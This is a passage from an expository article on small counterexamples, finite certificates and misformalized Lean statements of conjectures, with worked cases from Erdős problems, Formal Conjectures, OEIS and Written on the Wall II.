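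The ratio of the combined set is B's ratio times (S + 1)/2ⁿ. A has 2ⁿ different subset sums between 0 and S, so S + 1 is at least 2ⁿ and the ratio never goes down. If A = {1}, the factor is exactly 1 and the operation is the doubling step again. Combining {3, 5, 6, 7} with itself gives eight elements, the largest of which is 22 × 7 = 154, so the ratio is 154/2⁸ ≈ 0.60, which is worse than the original set's 7/16.

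In some other problems the violation does multiply. Consider sets of strings of length n made from the digits 0, 1 and 2. Call three different strings a line if, in every position, their digits are all equal or all different. The 2ⁿ strings that use only 0 and 1 contain no line, so one might conjecture that a set without lines has at most C·2ⁿ strings for some constant C. For n = 3, however, these nine strings contain no line:

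000, 011, 021, 101, 112, 122, 201, 212, 222

Joining k of these nine length-3 strings end to end, in every possible way, gives 9ᵏ strings of length 3k, which also contain no line. The conjecture allows at most C·8ᵏ. Since (9/8)ᵏ grows without limit, the nine strings refute the conjecture for every C. A reviewer who sees a small counterexample to a growth claim should therefore check whether copies of it can be combined before dismissing it as uninformative.

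Many counterexamples stop being counterexamples when enlarged. No prime lies strictly between 1 and 2, but this has no consequence for n = 2. A less obvious case is Goldbach's exception 5777, which is not a prime plus twice a square. Its multiple 9 × 5777 = 51,993 is not an exception, because 51,993 = 2·1² + 51,991 and 51,991 is prime. Multiplying by 9 turns a sum 2a² + p into 2(3a)² + 9p, but sums equal to 51,993 can also have values of a that are not multiples of 3.

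*GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) includes a counterexample only if it preserves the original hypotheses and quantifiers. The quantifiers determine whether one example is enough. Borcea and Brändén had asked whether certain coefficients of a class of polynomials always stay below a given limit. One polynomial of degree five shows that they don't, with a coefficient of 7,125 where the limit is 6,405. Another entry disproves an inequality between matrix norms with an unspecified constant C. One matrix could rule out only some values of C, so the disproof uses a family of matrices.

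### An infinite family against Conjecture 194

Written on the Wall II is a list of graph theory conjectures generated by a computer program, Graffiti.pc. Conjecture 194 is that a connected graph has a Hamiltonian path, which is a path that visits every vertex exactly once, whenever its independence number is at most 1 plus the average of its vertices' local independence numbers. The independence number of a graph is the size of its largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. A vertex's local independence number is the independence number of the graph formed by its neighbours.

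*Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194* (Beeley, 2026) refutes the conjecture with a graph on 18 vertices. Eleven vertices form a clique. Four more, with no edges among themselves, are each joined to every vertex of the clique. The last three are each joined by a single edge to a different one of these four.

The independence number is 4. The neighbours of each clique vertex also have independence number 4, so the clique vertices contribute 44 to the total. The four outer vertices contribute 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the three attached ones contribute 1 each. The total is 54 and the average is 3, so the hypothesis holds with equality. But a path can include a vertex of degree one only as an endpoint, and the graph has three such vertices, so it has no Hamiltonian path.

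This graph alone refutes the formal statement in Formal Conjectures, which listed the problem as open until August 2026. Beeley also proved in Lean that there are infinitely many counterexamples. For all integers s ≥ 1 and t ≥ 3, there is one with (s + 1)t² vertices and minimum degree s. The 18-vertex graph is the case s = 1, t = 3. For larger s, a clique of s vertices replaces each attached vertex.

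The family rules out several weaker versions of the conjecture that the single graph does not. Because it contains arbitrarily large counterexamples, the conjecture cannot be repaired by excluding graphs with fewer than 19 vertices, or even by restricting it to sufficiently large graphs. The family also contains infinitely many counterexamples for any minimum number of edges per vertex. Requiring at least two would therefore not repair the conjecture, although it would exclude the 18-vertex graph, where the three vertices that cause the failure are the only ones with one edge.

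The claim also fails if the inequality in its hypothesis is made strict. Adding a twelfth vertex to the clique of the 18-vertex graph raises the average to 58/19, about 3.05, and the graph still has no Hamiltonian path. Beeley proves this more generally in a written argument that the Lean file does not fully cover.

The proof also shows that the conjecture fails because an average over neighbourhoods does not reflect whether large parts of the graph are joined only at a single vertex. A theorem by Chvátal and Erdős has the same form as Conjecture 194 but replaces the average with the graph's connectivity, the number of vertices one must remove to disconnect it. Every graph in Beeley's family has at least three vertices that each disconnect it when removed, so the family gives no information about a version of the conjecture restricted to graphs without such vertices.

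### Certificates that cover a finite range

A certificate can also confirm a conjecture for every n up to some bound, and it then has the same limitation as a small counterexample. Erdős problem 364 concerns powerful numbers, which are divisible by p² whenever they are divisible by a prime p. There are infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both powerful, such as 8 and 9, but Erdős conjectured that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) proves in Lean that no such triple exists below 10¹⁴.

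Mian and Siddique's proof first rules out even starting points. If n is even, then either n or n + 2 is divisible by 2 but not by 4, so it is not powerful. So n and n + 2 must be odd powerful numbers. Every odd powerful number has the form a²b³ with a and b odd, so all of those below 10¹⁴ can be enumerated. Only seven pairs of them differ by 2. The first is 25 and 27, and the number between them, 26, is not powerful because it is divisible by 2 but not by 4. A similar check eliminates the other six. To keep memory use manageable, Mian and Siddique split the enumeration into 3,204 pieces, which took the kernel about 30 hours of processor time.

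They also proved in Lean that the full conjecture implies each bounded version. The converse doesn't hold, and they state that no finite verification can settle the conjecture. Older searches without a formal proof reach 10²², so the new certificate makes the evidence more reliable but doesn't extend its range. A weaker claim, that there are only finitely many triples, follows from the abc conjecture, an unproved statement about sums of whole numbers. The certificate has no bearing on this claim, which allows finitely many exceptions.

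Larger triples are unlikely, by a heuristic argument like the one for Goldbach's exceptions. There are about 2.17√X powerful numbers up to X. If they were scattered at random with this density, the expected number of triples beyond 10¹⁴ would be less than one millionth.

Erdős problem 647 asks whether there is an n above 24 for which m + τ(m) is at most n + 2 for every m below n, where τ(m) is the number of divisors of m. A single m can exclude several values of n. For example, 24 has eight divisors, so 24 + τ(24) = 32, which exceeds n + 2 for every n from 25 to 29. Similarly, 28 excludes 29 to 31, and 30 excludes 31 to 35. *A Kernel-Checked Exclusion Certificate for Erdős Problem 647* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) continues this chain to 10⁹ with 6,685,922 such numbers, and Lean's kernel checked that they leave no gap.

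In January 2026 someone claimed a full solution using the same idea. The argument needed the excluded intervals to keep overlapping forever, which Terence Tao pointed out was unproved and probably false. The accompanying Lean file assumed this overlap as an axiom, so it compiled without a proof of the overlap.

Extending the chain cannot settle the problem. Its length grows by a factor of about 6.5 to 7 each time the range grows tenfold, and reaching 10¹² would take around two billion numbers. Other searches, which rely partly on unverified computation, have found no solution up to about 9.17 × 10¹⁸. If a solution exists beyond that, it could be easy to check, and the answer to Erdős's question would be yes. It would still be open whether there are infinitely many solutions, which Erdős thought "extremely doubtful".

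### Erdős problem 848 and its unfinished remainder

For Erdős problem 848, the proof for large numbers came first. Let A be a set of integers from 1 to N such that ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime for all a and b in A, including a = b. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is a multiple of 25. Remainder 18 also works, because 18 × 18 + 1 = 325, but numbers with the two remainders cannot be mixed freely, because 7 × 18 + 1 = 127 is prime. The question is whether any such set can be larger than the one with remainder 7, which contains about 1/25 of the numbers up to N.

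Sawhney, in *On A ⊆ [N] such that ab+1 is never squarefree*, proved that none can be larger once N exceeds some unspecified N₀. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how GPT-5 Pro assisted with the proof. In *Erdős Problem 848* (January 2026), the Lean user vibecodermcswaggins announced a formal proof of about 3,900 lines, written with AI assistance.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 848*, a page of the Formal Conjectures documentation, defines `Erdos848For N` as the claim for one value of N. The question and the theorem then differ only in their quantifiers:

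```
∀ N, Erdos848For N
∃ N₀, ∀ N ≥ N₀, Erdos848For N
```

Whether Sawhney's theorem solves the problem depends on how the problem is stated. The GPT-5 paper states problem 848 for sufficiently large N and calls the proof a full solution. Bloom states it without that restriction in *Erdős Problem #848* and, as of May 2026, listed it as "Resolved up to a finite check".

That finite check still appears to be open, and it is very large. In March 2026 Sothanaphan worked out an explicit value for N₀, and *On an exp(1185) Attempt for Erdős Problem #848* (2026) lowered it to e¹⁴²⁰, a number with 617 digits. N₀ is this large because the proof has a narrow margin. In the critical case, the argument limits A to about 0.0379 of the numbers up to N, plus error terms, and the total has to stay below 1/25 = 0.04, which leaves about 0.0021 for the errors. The largest errors involve the share of numbers up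 to N that are prime and total roughly 3/log N, so log N has to be about 1,400 or more. Finishing the check will take a proof with a wider margin, or an argument that handles long ranges of N at once, as Siksek's did for sums of seven cubes, because the range is too large for faster computers to cover.

When the threshold is lower, the arguments for small and large values can cover every case between them. *A Complete Answer to Erdős Problem 690* (2026) proves its theorem for k from 4 to 8,600,001 and, separately, for every larger k. In *The cardinality of a set containing the pairwise sums of four positive integers* (2026), the general argument starts low enough for a computer to check the remaining cases down to n = 6, and the Lean file includes those computations.

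Erdős conjectured that for n > 4 the central binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n, is divisible by the square of a prime. According to MathWorld's *Erdős Squarefree Conjecture*, Sárközy's theorem settled this for all sufficiently large n, Goetgheluck and Vardi verified finite ranges in 1988 and 1991, and Granville and Ramaré completed the proof in 1996.

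## Errors in the formal statement

Goldbach's claim about odd numbers, as he stated it, is false at 5777. A conjecture's Lean translation can also be false when the conjecture itself is not, because the person or model that translated it made a mistake. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal one is called a misformalization. For example, a misformalization may fail at n = 0 even though the conjecture holds for every n.

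Many misformalizations fail only at zero, at one or in some other degenerate case, where the informal conjecture either holds or does not apply. Refuting such a formal statement can be mistaken for finding a finite exception to the conjecture.

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 misformalizations. In *Formal Conjectures*, they sort them by whether the fault lies with the translation or with the source:

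| Where the fault lies | Type of error | Cases fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation, such as a wrong quantifier or a dropped hypothesis | 140 |
| Translation | Semantic: the formalizer overlooked how Lean treats a type or operation | 103 |
| Translation | Syntactic: Lean reads the expression differently, for instance because of a bracket | 9 |
| Source leaves something out | Implicit convention | 23 |
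| Source is wrong | Reporting error, such as a typo that later papers repeat | 15 |
| Source is wrong | Mathematical error | 1 |

Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 faults in the table. The table counts only faults that somebody noticed, and people are more likely to notice a fault if it makes the statement easy to prove or refute.

### Zero as a natural number

A formalizer can easily forget that Lean's natural numbers start at 0. These two lines differ only in the condition that n is positive:

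```
∀ n : ℕ, HasValue n
∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → HasValue n
```

In August 2026, Adamczewski told SeqFan, a mailing list for OEIS enthusiasts, that language models had settled many of the 492 OEIS conjectures (*Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, 2026). D. S. McNeil, a reader of the list, found an odd disproof among the results. The OEIS conjecture was that a(n) exists for every positive integer n, but the Lean version left out "positive", and the disproof used n = 0. This is a weaker result than the refutation at n = 1 of the invented conjecture about primes, because that conjecture did cover n = 1.

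The same oversight inside a definition can affect every theorem that uses it. Formal Conjectures has a definition of polynomial growth for groups. The growth function counts the elements that one can write as a product of at most n generators or their inverses, and a group has polynomial growth if this count is at most C·nᵈ for some C and d. The maintainers changed the first of these lines into the second:

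```
∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
∀ n > 0, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
```

At n = 0, the count is 1 because the only product of zero generators is the identity. The right-hand side is 0 unless d = 0, so the bound can hold only when d = 0. The bound is then a constant, which only finite groups satisfy. So under the first line, no infinite group has polynomial growth.

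Gromov's theorem states that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth exactly when it is virtually nilpotent, a condition that every abelian group meets. Under the faulty definition, the integers under addition would refute this theorem. Their growth function is 2n + 1, which is at most 3n for every n ≥ 1, so the bound fails only at n = 0, where the function is 1 and the bound is 0.

### Default values and truncated subtraction

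A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. Mathlib therefore gives default values to expressions that mathematicians leave undefined: 1/0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. This doesn't make Lean inconsistent, since theorems about division include the condition that the denominator isn't zero wherever they need it. But a conjecture stated without that condition is true only if it also holds for the default value.

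Erdős problem 480 shows how a default value can combine with a condition on the wrong variable. Take any infinite sequence of numbers x₁, x₂, … between 0 and 1. The question is whether infinitely many pairs m, n satisfy |xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5·n). The formal statement required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. In simplified form:

```
{(m, n) : ℕ × ℕ | m ≠ 0 ∧ |x (m + n) - x m| ≤ 1 / (√5 * n)}.Infinite
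```

If n = 0, the left-hand side of the inequality is |xₘ − xₘ| = 0, and the right-hand side is 1/0, which is also 0 in Lean. So for any sequence, the infinitely many pairs (m, 0) with m ≥ 1 all satisfy the condition. This error made the statement trivially true instead of false. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) mentions it among the errors found when Boris Alexeev ran the prover Aristotle on the Erdős problems.

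Truncated subtraction can produce false exceptions even in school algebra. The identity n² − 5n + 6 = (n − 2)(n − 3) holds for every integer, but its Lean version for natural numbers is false:

```
∀ n : ℕ, n ^ 2 - 5 * n + 6 = (n - 2) * (n - 3)
```

For n from 0 to 4, 5n is at least n², so Lean evaluates n² − 5n as 0 and the left-hand side as 6. The right-hand side is 0 for n up to 3, and 2 for n = 4. From n = 5 on, no subtraction is truncated and the two sides agree. Declaring n as an integer removes all five failures. When the positive part of an expression outgrows the part subtracted from it, truncation can only change finitely many values, so the misformalized statement usually fails at small n and holds for all large n.

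Programs can search for these hazards. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers that look for a division or a natural-number subtraction, try to prove from the conditions in the statement that it is safe, and report a warning if they fail. Across 13 versions of five collections of competition and textbook problems, the checkers reported warnings for 1,518 divisions and 796 subtractions. The versions overlap, and a warning may be a false alarm because the checker missed a condition stated elsewhere. Of the 4,833 warnings of all types, 398 came with a machine-checkable proof of a defect, such as a counterexample.

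### Quantifiers and brackets

Swapping "for every" and "there is" can turn a hard question into a trivial one. Erdős problem 944 asks whether, for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, some graph needs exactly k colours and has certain further properties. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures had to replace the first line below with the second:

```
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ G : SimpleGraph V, G.IsErdos944 k r
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
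```

The first line fixes the vertex set V before k, so graphs on the same vertices have to work for every k. If V has ten vertices, ten colours are always enough, so the claim fails at k = 11. The second line lets V depend on k and r.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, found a similar fault when they ran a simple proof-search program on 236 targets listed as open in Formal Conjectures. Problem 16 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks for the largest size of a certain kind of set as a function of N, but the formal statement required a single number that was correct for every N.

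Misplacing a bracket can have the same effect. For Erdős problem 1054, add up the divisors of a number m one at a time, starting from 1, and let f(n) be the smallest m for which one of the running totals equals n. One part of the problem asks whether the ratio f(n)/n takes arbitrarily large values as n grows. The first line below is the faulty version, and ⊤ stands for infinity:

```
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)
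atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤
```

The bracket in the first line encloses the whole equation, so the line means that f(n)/n is infinite for infinitely many n. This is false because f(n) is a natural number, so the ratio is finite for every positive n. Refuting it requires no knowledge of divisors and does not answer the question about growth.

### A missing "sufficiently large"

Number theorists often omit the words "sufficiently large" because their readers supply them. In problem 58 on the same list, Green supposes that A and B are subsets of {1, …, N}, each with at least N^0.49 elements, and asks whether some sum of an element of A and an element of B must be composite. Google DeepMind's *Ben Green's Open Problem 58*, a page of the Formal Conjectures documentation, states this for every N ≥ 1. The maintainers later restricted it to large N. In outline, with the conditions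 on size replaced by dots, the two versions are:

```
∀ N ≥ 1, ∀ A ⊆ Icc 1 N, ∀ B ⊆ Icc 1 N, … → ∃ m ∈ A + B, m.Composite
∀ᶠ N in atTop, ∀ A ⊆ Icc 1 N, ∀ B ⊆ Icc 1 N, … → ∃ m ∈ A + B, m.Composite
```

The first version fails at N = 1 when A and B are both {1}. Each set has one element, which meets the size requirement because 1^0.49 = 1, and the only sum is 2, a prime.

Starting at N = 2 would not have repaired the statement, because it also fails at N = 4. There each set needs two elements, since 4^0.49 is about 1.97, and the sets {1, 3} and {2, 4} have the sums 3, 5 and 7, which are all prime. Excluding small exceptions one at a time would mean guessing where they stop. The second version makes its claim only for all sufficiently large N, so it allows any finite number of exceptions.

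*Formal Conjectures* classifies this fault as an implicit convention. It doesn't report how the maintainers found the fault, so a human reader may have noticed it rather than a prover. If a prover had refuted the first version, its proof would also have refuted the English sentence read literally, but Green would have learned nothing about large N.

### Missing hypotheses

Erdős problem 56 concerns sets of integers from 1 to N that contain no k + 1 pairwise coprime elements. The multiples of the first k primes form such a set, because among any k + 1 of them, two must share one of the k primes. Erdős asked whether this is always the largest such set. Ahlswede and Khachatrian found a counterexample at k = 212.

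Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this problem as one where Aristotle exposed a missing hypothesis. In simplified Lean, with suitable definitions of the two invented names, a version with no condition relating N to k looks like this:

```
∀ N k : ℕ, ∀ A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N,
  NoCoprime A (k + 1) → A.card ≤ (multiples N k).card
```

At N = k = 2, the set {1, 2} has only two elements, so it cannot contain three coprime ones. It is larger than the set of multiples of 2 or 3 up to 2, which is just {2}, so the claim is false. Requiring N to be at least the k-th prime, here 3, excludes this case. An evaluator who scored only the verdict would accept a refutation at N = k = 2, since the real conjecture is also false, even though that refutation uses none of the work behind the counterexample at k = 212.

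A missing hypothesis can also let an edge case refute an asymptotic claim. In a thread about Formal Conjectures that Firsching (2025) opened in *Discussion*, the number theorist Alex Kontorovich described using Claude to write a Lean statement of the Bateman–Horn conjecture, which predicts how many n up to x make several given polynomials prime at once. Will Sawin noticed that the formula lacked a factor, the product of the polynomials' degrees. For n² + 1, leaving it out doubles the prediction, because a number near n² is about half as likely to be prime as a number near n.

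Paul Lezeau then noticed that the statement allowed constant polynomials. The constant polynomial 5 is prime for every n, so roughly x values of n up to x count, but the formula gives at most a constant times x/log x, a share that tends to zero as x grows. Adding "for sufficiently large x" would not help, because the claim is already about large x and the problem is the choice of polynomial. Kontorovich added a condition requiring the polynomials to be nonconstant.

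In other cases the missing hypothesis is part of a definition that specialists take for granted. Moalla and colleagues' program produced a short disproof of a Lean version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture is that any smooth four-dimensional manifold that is homotopy equivalent to the 4-sphere, which is a loose kind of equivalence, is also equivalent to it in a stricter sense. Topologists normally require a manifold to be Hausdorff, which means that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. The Lean statement omitted this condition, called `T2Space` in Mathlib, and a non-Hausdorff space is a counterexample to it. The maintainers added the condition and kept a Lean counterexample to the old statement.

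### The wrong sequence or invariant

A formal statement can have the right logical structure and still be about the wrong object. Less than three hours after Adamczewski's announcement, Antti Karttunen warned the list that one disproof, for a conjecture in OEIS entry A379240, was certainly wrong. The error was a confusion between sequences A376418 and A129251. Adamczewski replied that this case and the one at n = 0 were both misformalizations. The proofs established the statements in the Lean files, but those statements did not match the intended conjectures. The model that wrote the proofs was asked only to settle the formal statement, which a different model had written months earlier.

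Two conjectures from Written on the Wall II, the computer-generated list that also contains Conjecture 194, turned out to be true once their Lean statements were right. Conjecture 100 gives an upper bound on the independence number of a connected graph:

> independence number ≤ ⌈(L + D/2) / 2⌉

L is the largest independence number of any vertex's neighbourhood, and the brackets mean rounding up. D is the square root of the sum of the squared degrees in the graph's complement, which has an edge wherever the graph has none. The Lean version used the degrees of the graph itself instead.

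A star with five leaves, which is one central vertex joined to five others, refutes that version. The leaves have no edges between them, so the independence number is 5, and L is also 5. In the star, the centre has degree 5 and each leaf has degree 1, so the faulty D is √30 ≈ 5.48 and the bound is ⌈3.87⌉ = 4. In the complement, the centre has degree 0 and each leaf has degree 4, so the correct D is √80 ≈ 8.94 and the bound is ⌈4.74⌉ = 5, which equals the independence number.

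Every star with more than five leaves also refutes the faulty version, but these counterexamples are irrelevant because they concern a bound that nobody had conjectured. For Conjecture 194, infinitely many counterexamples were strong evidence against the conjecture because they ruled out repairing it by restricting it to large graphs.

Conjecture 314 claims that all minimal total dominating sets have the same size in any connected triangle-free graph whose induced paths have at most four vertices. A total dominating set is a set of vertices such that every vertex of the graph has a neighbour in the set. An induced path is one whose vertices have no edges between them other than those of the path. The Lean version used a different measure of induced paths. Moalla and colleagues corrected both statements, and their program then proved both conjectures using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

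### Test lemmas and trial proofs

One safeguard is to prove simple facts about a new definition before using it in a conjecture. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 such tests, and about 98 percent of them have proofs. Consider a definition there of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, before and after its correction:

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

No polynomial satisfies the first line, because every coefficient beyond a polynomial's degree is 0, which is even. Trying to prove that 1 + X satisfies it would have revealed the error immediately.

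In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) made their agent prove the first few terms of each OEIS sequence before it attempted the conjecture. Both of the faulty statements that SeqFan's readers found were OEIS conjectures. This test checks the sequence's definition, so it cannot reveal that the conjecture covers n = 0 by mistake. It catches a mix-up between two sequences only if it covers the sequence in question and the two differ in the terms it checks.

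Known theorems are more demanding tests. Firsching explains that Formal Conjectures includes solved variants of open problems partly to stress-test the definitions. If a prover refutes the formal statement of a known theorem, the Lean code contains an error. The integers, for example, would have been a counterexample to the formal statement of Gromov's theorem. Lezeau also recommends proving known implications between conjectures. The Bateman–Horn conjecture implies an older conjecture by Schinzel, so a failed attempt to prove this implication in Lean may point to a mistake in one of the two formal statements.

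Provers can also test the conjecture itself. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on new submissions before accepting them, and regularly on the whole collection. When they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs by hand, they mostly find misformalizations, and a refutation that takes little effort to find is especially suspicious.

The same method can expose vague wording in the source. Erdős problems 125 and 741(i) used "density" without specifying which kind. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent solved both problems with "density" read as natural density. This led to problem 125 being reworded to use "lower density" and problem 741(i) to use "upper density", and the agent then solved the new versions too.

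A trial run finds only faults that make a statement easy to settle. AlphaProof could probably have refuted the Bateman–Horn statement through a constant polynomial, but exposing the missing factor through n² + 1 would have required a precise upper bound on the number of primes of that form. A prover can fail on a hard statement whether or not the statement is correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two small provers 20 statements with proven defects, and neither solved any. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two, so failure was very weak evidence of whether a statement was sound.

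### Translating back and human review

Another check is to have a model restate the Lean code in ordinary language, so that mathematicians who don't read Lean can compare it with the source. Adamczewski did this for every accepted proof in the OEIS experiments, giving the model the OEIS entry for comparison. In the case at n = 0, the model's account of the proof identified the discrepancy and included a warning that the argument "does not by itself disprove the canonically stated conjecture". But the model wrote this account after the scoring, when the benchmark had already counted the conjecture as settled. Having the model compare the formal statements with their OEIS entries before scoring would have taken little work.

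Restating a Lean statement in English helps reveal an error only if the English preserves the error. Both Lean lines about `HasValue` translate naturally as "for all n", and a reader will assume that n is positive.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked models directly whether a formal statement matched its source, using 92 problems whose errors they already knew. GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct, so a person would still have to check every warning. It was much better at detecting missing conditions and mismatched definitions than outright mistranslations. Newer models may do better.

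In Firsching's thread, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent Lean user, wrote that he "would never trust AI to state definitions and conjectures". He doubted that a model saves any time if a person has to check everything it writes. Kontorovich agreed that the checking is necessary but found it much easier to edit a draft than to write one. He missed both Bateman–Horn errors, which other mathematicians caught in review, and he took responsibility for them.

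Reviewed statements can still contain errors. The Formal Conjectures maintainers audited 100 of their reviewed statements, drawn at random from those not listed as open, and found 14 that were unfaithful, a count they treat as a minimum. Seven differed slightly from the intended meaning but were still valid problems and at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended.

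To find the error in the formal statement of Green's problem, a reviewer has to know that Green was asking about large N. Comparing the formal statement with the English isn't enough, because neither excludes N = 1.

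## Accurate formal statements of unintended questions

Green left out only words that a number theorist would supply. Authors sometimes misstate their questions in ways that are harder to notice. A prover can then settle the published question without answering the intended one, and this happens with proofs as well as refutations.

### Two versions of Erdős problem 124

The numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 are the sums of distinct powers of 3. They begin 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13. Every base d has a similar list. Erdős problem 124 is about a finite set of bases, each at least 3, and the sums formed by taking one number from each base's list. If the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, is every sufficiently large integer such a sum? Bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

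Erdős asked this in two forms. The 1996 version, which he posed with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Li, excludes all powers below dᵏ for some fixed k ≥ 1 and requires that the bases have no common factor. Two problem collections from 1997, under Erdős's name alone, allow every power, including d⁰ = 1, and drop the condition on common factors. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of the Formal Conjectures documentation, states both. In outline, with the 1997 version first:

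```
∀ D : Finset ℕ, (∀ d ∈ D, 3 ≤ d) → 1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ D, ((d : ℚ) - 1)⁻¹ →
  ∀ᶠ n in atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0

∀ k ≠ 0, ∀ D : Finset ℕ, (∀ d ∈ D, 3 ≤ d) → 1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ D, ((d : ℚ) - 1)⁻¹ →
  D.gcd id = 1 → ∀ᶠ n in atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d k
```

The second version needs the condition on common factors. For the bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18, the fractions add up to about 1.05, but without the number 1, every available power is a multiple of 3, so every sum is too.

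In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's prover Aristotle on the 1997 version, and it produced a complete Lean proof. The proof is short and uses a known result called Brown's criterion. If an infinite, nondecreasing list of positive integers starts with 1, and every later entry is at most 1 more than the sum of the entries before it, then every positive integer is a sum of entries, each used at most once. To see why, suppose the entries so far give every integer from 0 to their total T. Adding the next entry s to each of these sums gives every integer from s to s + T. Since s is at most T + 1, there is no gap between the two ranges.

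Suppose all the powers of all the bases are listed in increasing order, and let s be any entry. For each base d, let dᵐ be the first power that doesn't come before s, so dᵐ ≥ s. The earlier powers of d add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (s − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1 over all the bases, the entries before s total at least s − 1. So the criterion holds, and it gives every positive integer, not only the large ones.

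The argument fails for the 1996 version. With bases 3, 4 and 7 and k = 1, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, and no sum equals 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. For a later entry s, the same estimate guarantees only that the earlier entries total at least s − 4, but the criterion requires s − 1. Gaps among the small sums can also carry over to larger ones.

In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Kevin Buzzard first responded that someone who cared about the Erdős problems should confirm the statement before everyone got excited. Bloom confirmed that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source and that the proof was correct. He compared its difficulty to that of a mathematical competition problem and added that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. Alexeev agreed that the 1996 problem was still open. In *Erdős Problem 124 (Solved Variant)*, another Lean user,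 cameronfreer, formalized the easy version separately and warned in the description that it is not the open conjecture. Google DeepMind's page credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the easy version and lists no solver for the 1996 one, which still appears to be open.

### A missing condition in Erdős problem 75

The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that the ends of every edge differ. It can be infinite, as in problem 74. The smallest infinite size is ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers, and the next is ℵ₁. Erdős problem 75 is the question of whether there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ such that, for every ε > 0 and every sufficiently large n, any n of its vertices contain an independent set (a set with no edges among its vertices) of size greater than n^(1−ε).

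Bloom's website had copied this accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But Erdős had left out the condition that the graph should also have only ℵ₁ vertices.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent Aletheia answered the version without this condition using a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson. The theorem provides a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any n vertices can be coloured with at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. The most common colour then covers at least n/(log₂ log₂ n + 3) of them, which is more than n^(1−ε) for large n, and these vertices form an independent set. The argument is correct, but the theorem doesn't limit the number of vertices in the whole graph.

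Another internal model worked on a stronger question from the same paper, where the independent set must contain at least a fixed fraction of the n vertices. Its solution uses a shift graph, whose vertices are the pairs (x, y) with x < y from an ordered set D, with (x, y) joined to (y, z). If each element of D is put into a set S independently with probability 1/2, then each of any n given vertices (x, y) has probability 1/4 of having x in S and y outside it, so some choice of S gives at least n/4 such vertices. No two of them are joined, because if (x, y) and (y, z) were both chosen, y would have to be both outside and inside S.

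The missing condition matters a great deal for this graph. Give each element of D its own string of 0s and 1s, and colour (x, y) by the first position where the strings of x and y differ, together with x's digit there. If (x, y) and (y, z) had the same colour, x and y would have the same digit at a position where they differ. With infinite strings that have one digit for each whole number, there are enough strings to label ℵ₁ elements, and the colouring uses only ℵ₀ colours. So any ℵ₁ vertices of a shift graph need at most ℵ₀ colours. To reach chromatic number ℵ₁, the model's construction needs a larger D, and therefore more vertices than Erdős intended. (The model also made an invalid step, which Feng and colleagues repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, that there are exactly ℵ₁ infinite strings of this kind.)

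Feng and colleagues discovered the missing condition only when they consulted outside experts. Both solutions were in ordinary mathematical prose, but formalizing them wouldn't have helped, since a Lean statement copied from the website would have left out the condition too. Joseph Myers similarly wrote in Zulip Chat Archive (2026) that having a model formalize its own solutions can help separate flawed from correct ones, but helps less in deciding whether the results are interesting.

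### Reconstructing the limits in Erdős problem 728

Erdős problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. Both a and b have to be at least εn for some small ε, and a + b has to exceed n by more than C log n. The wording on Bloom's site gave no upper limit on a and b, and the obvious limit, n, is not strict enough. The site's note on the problem, which Open-access mathematical research insights reproduces, gives these easy solutions:

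| Upper limit | Easy solution | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
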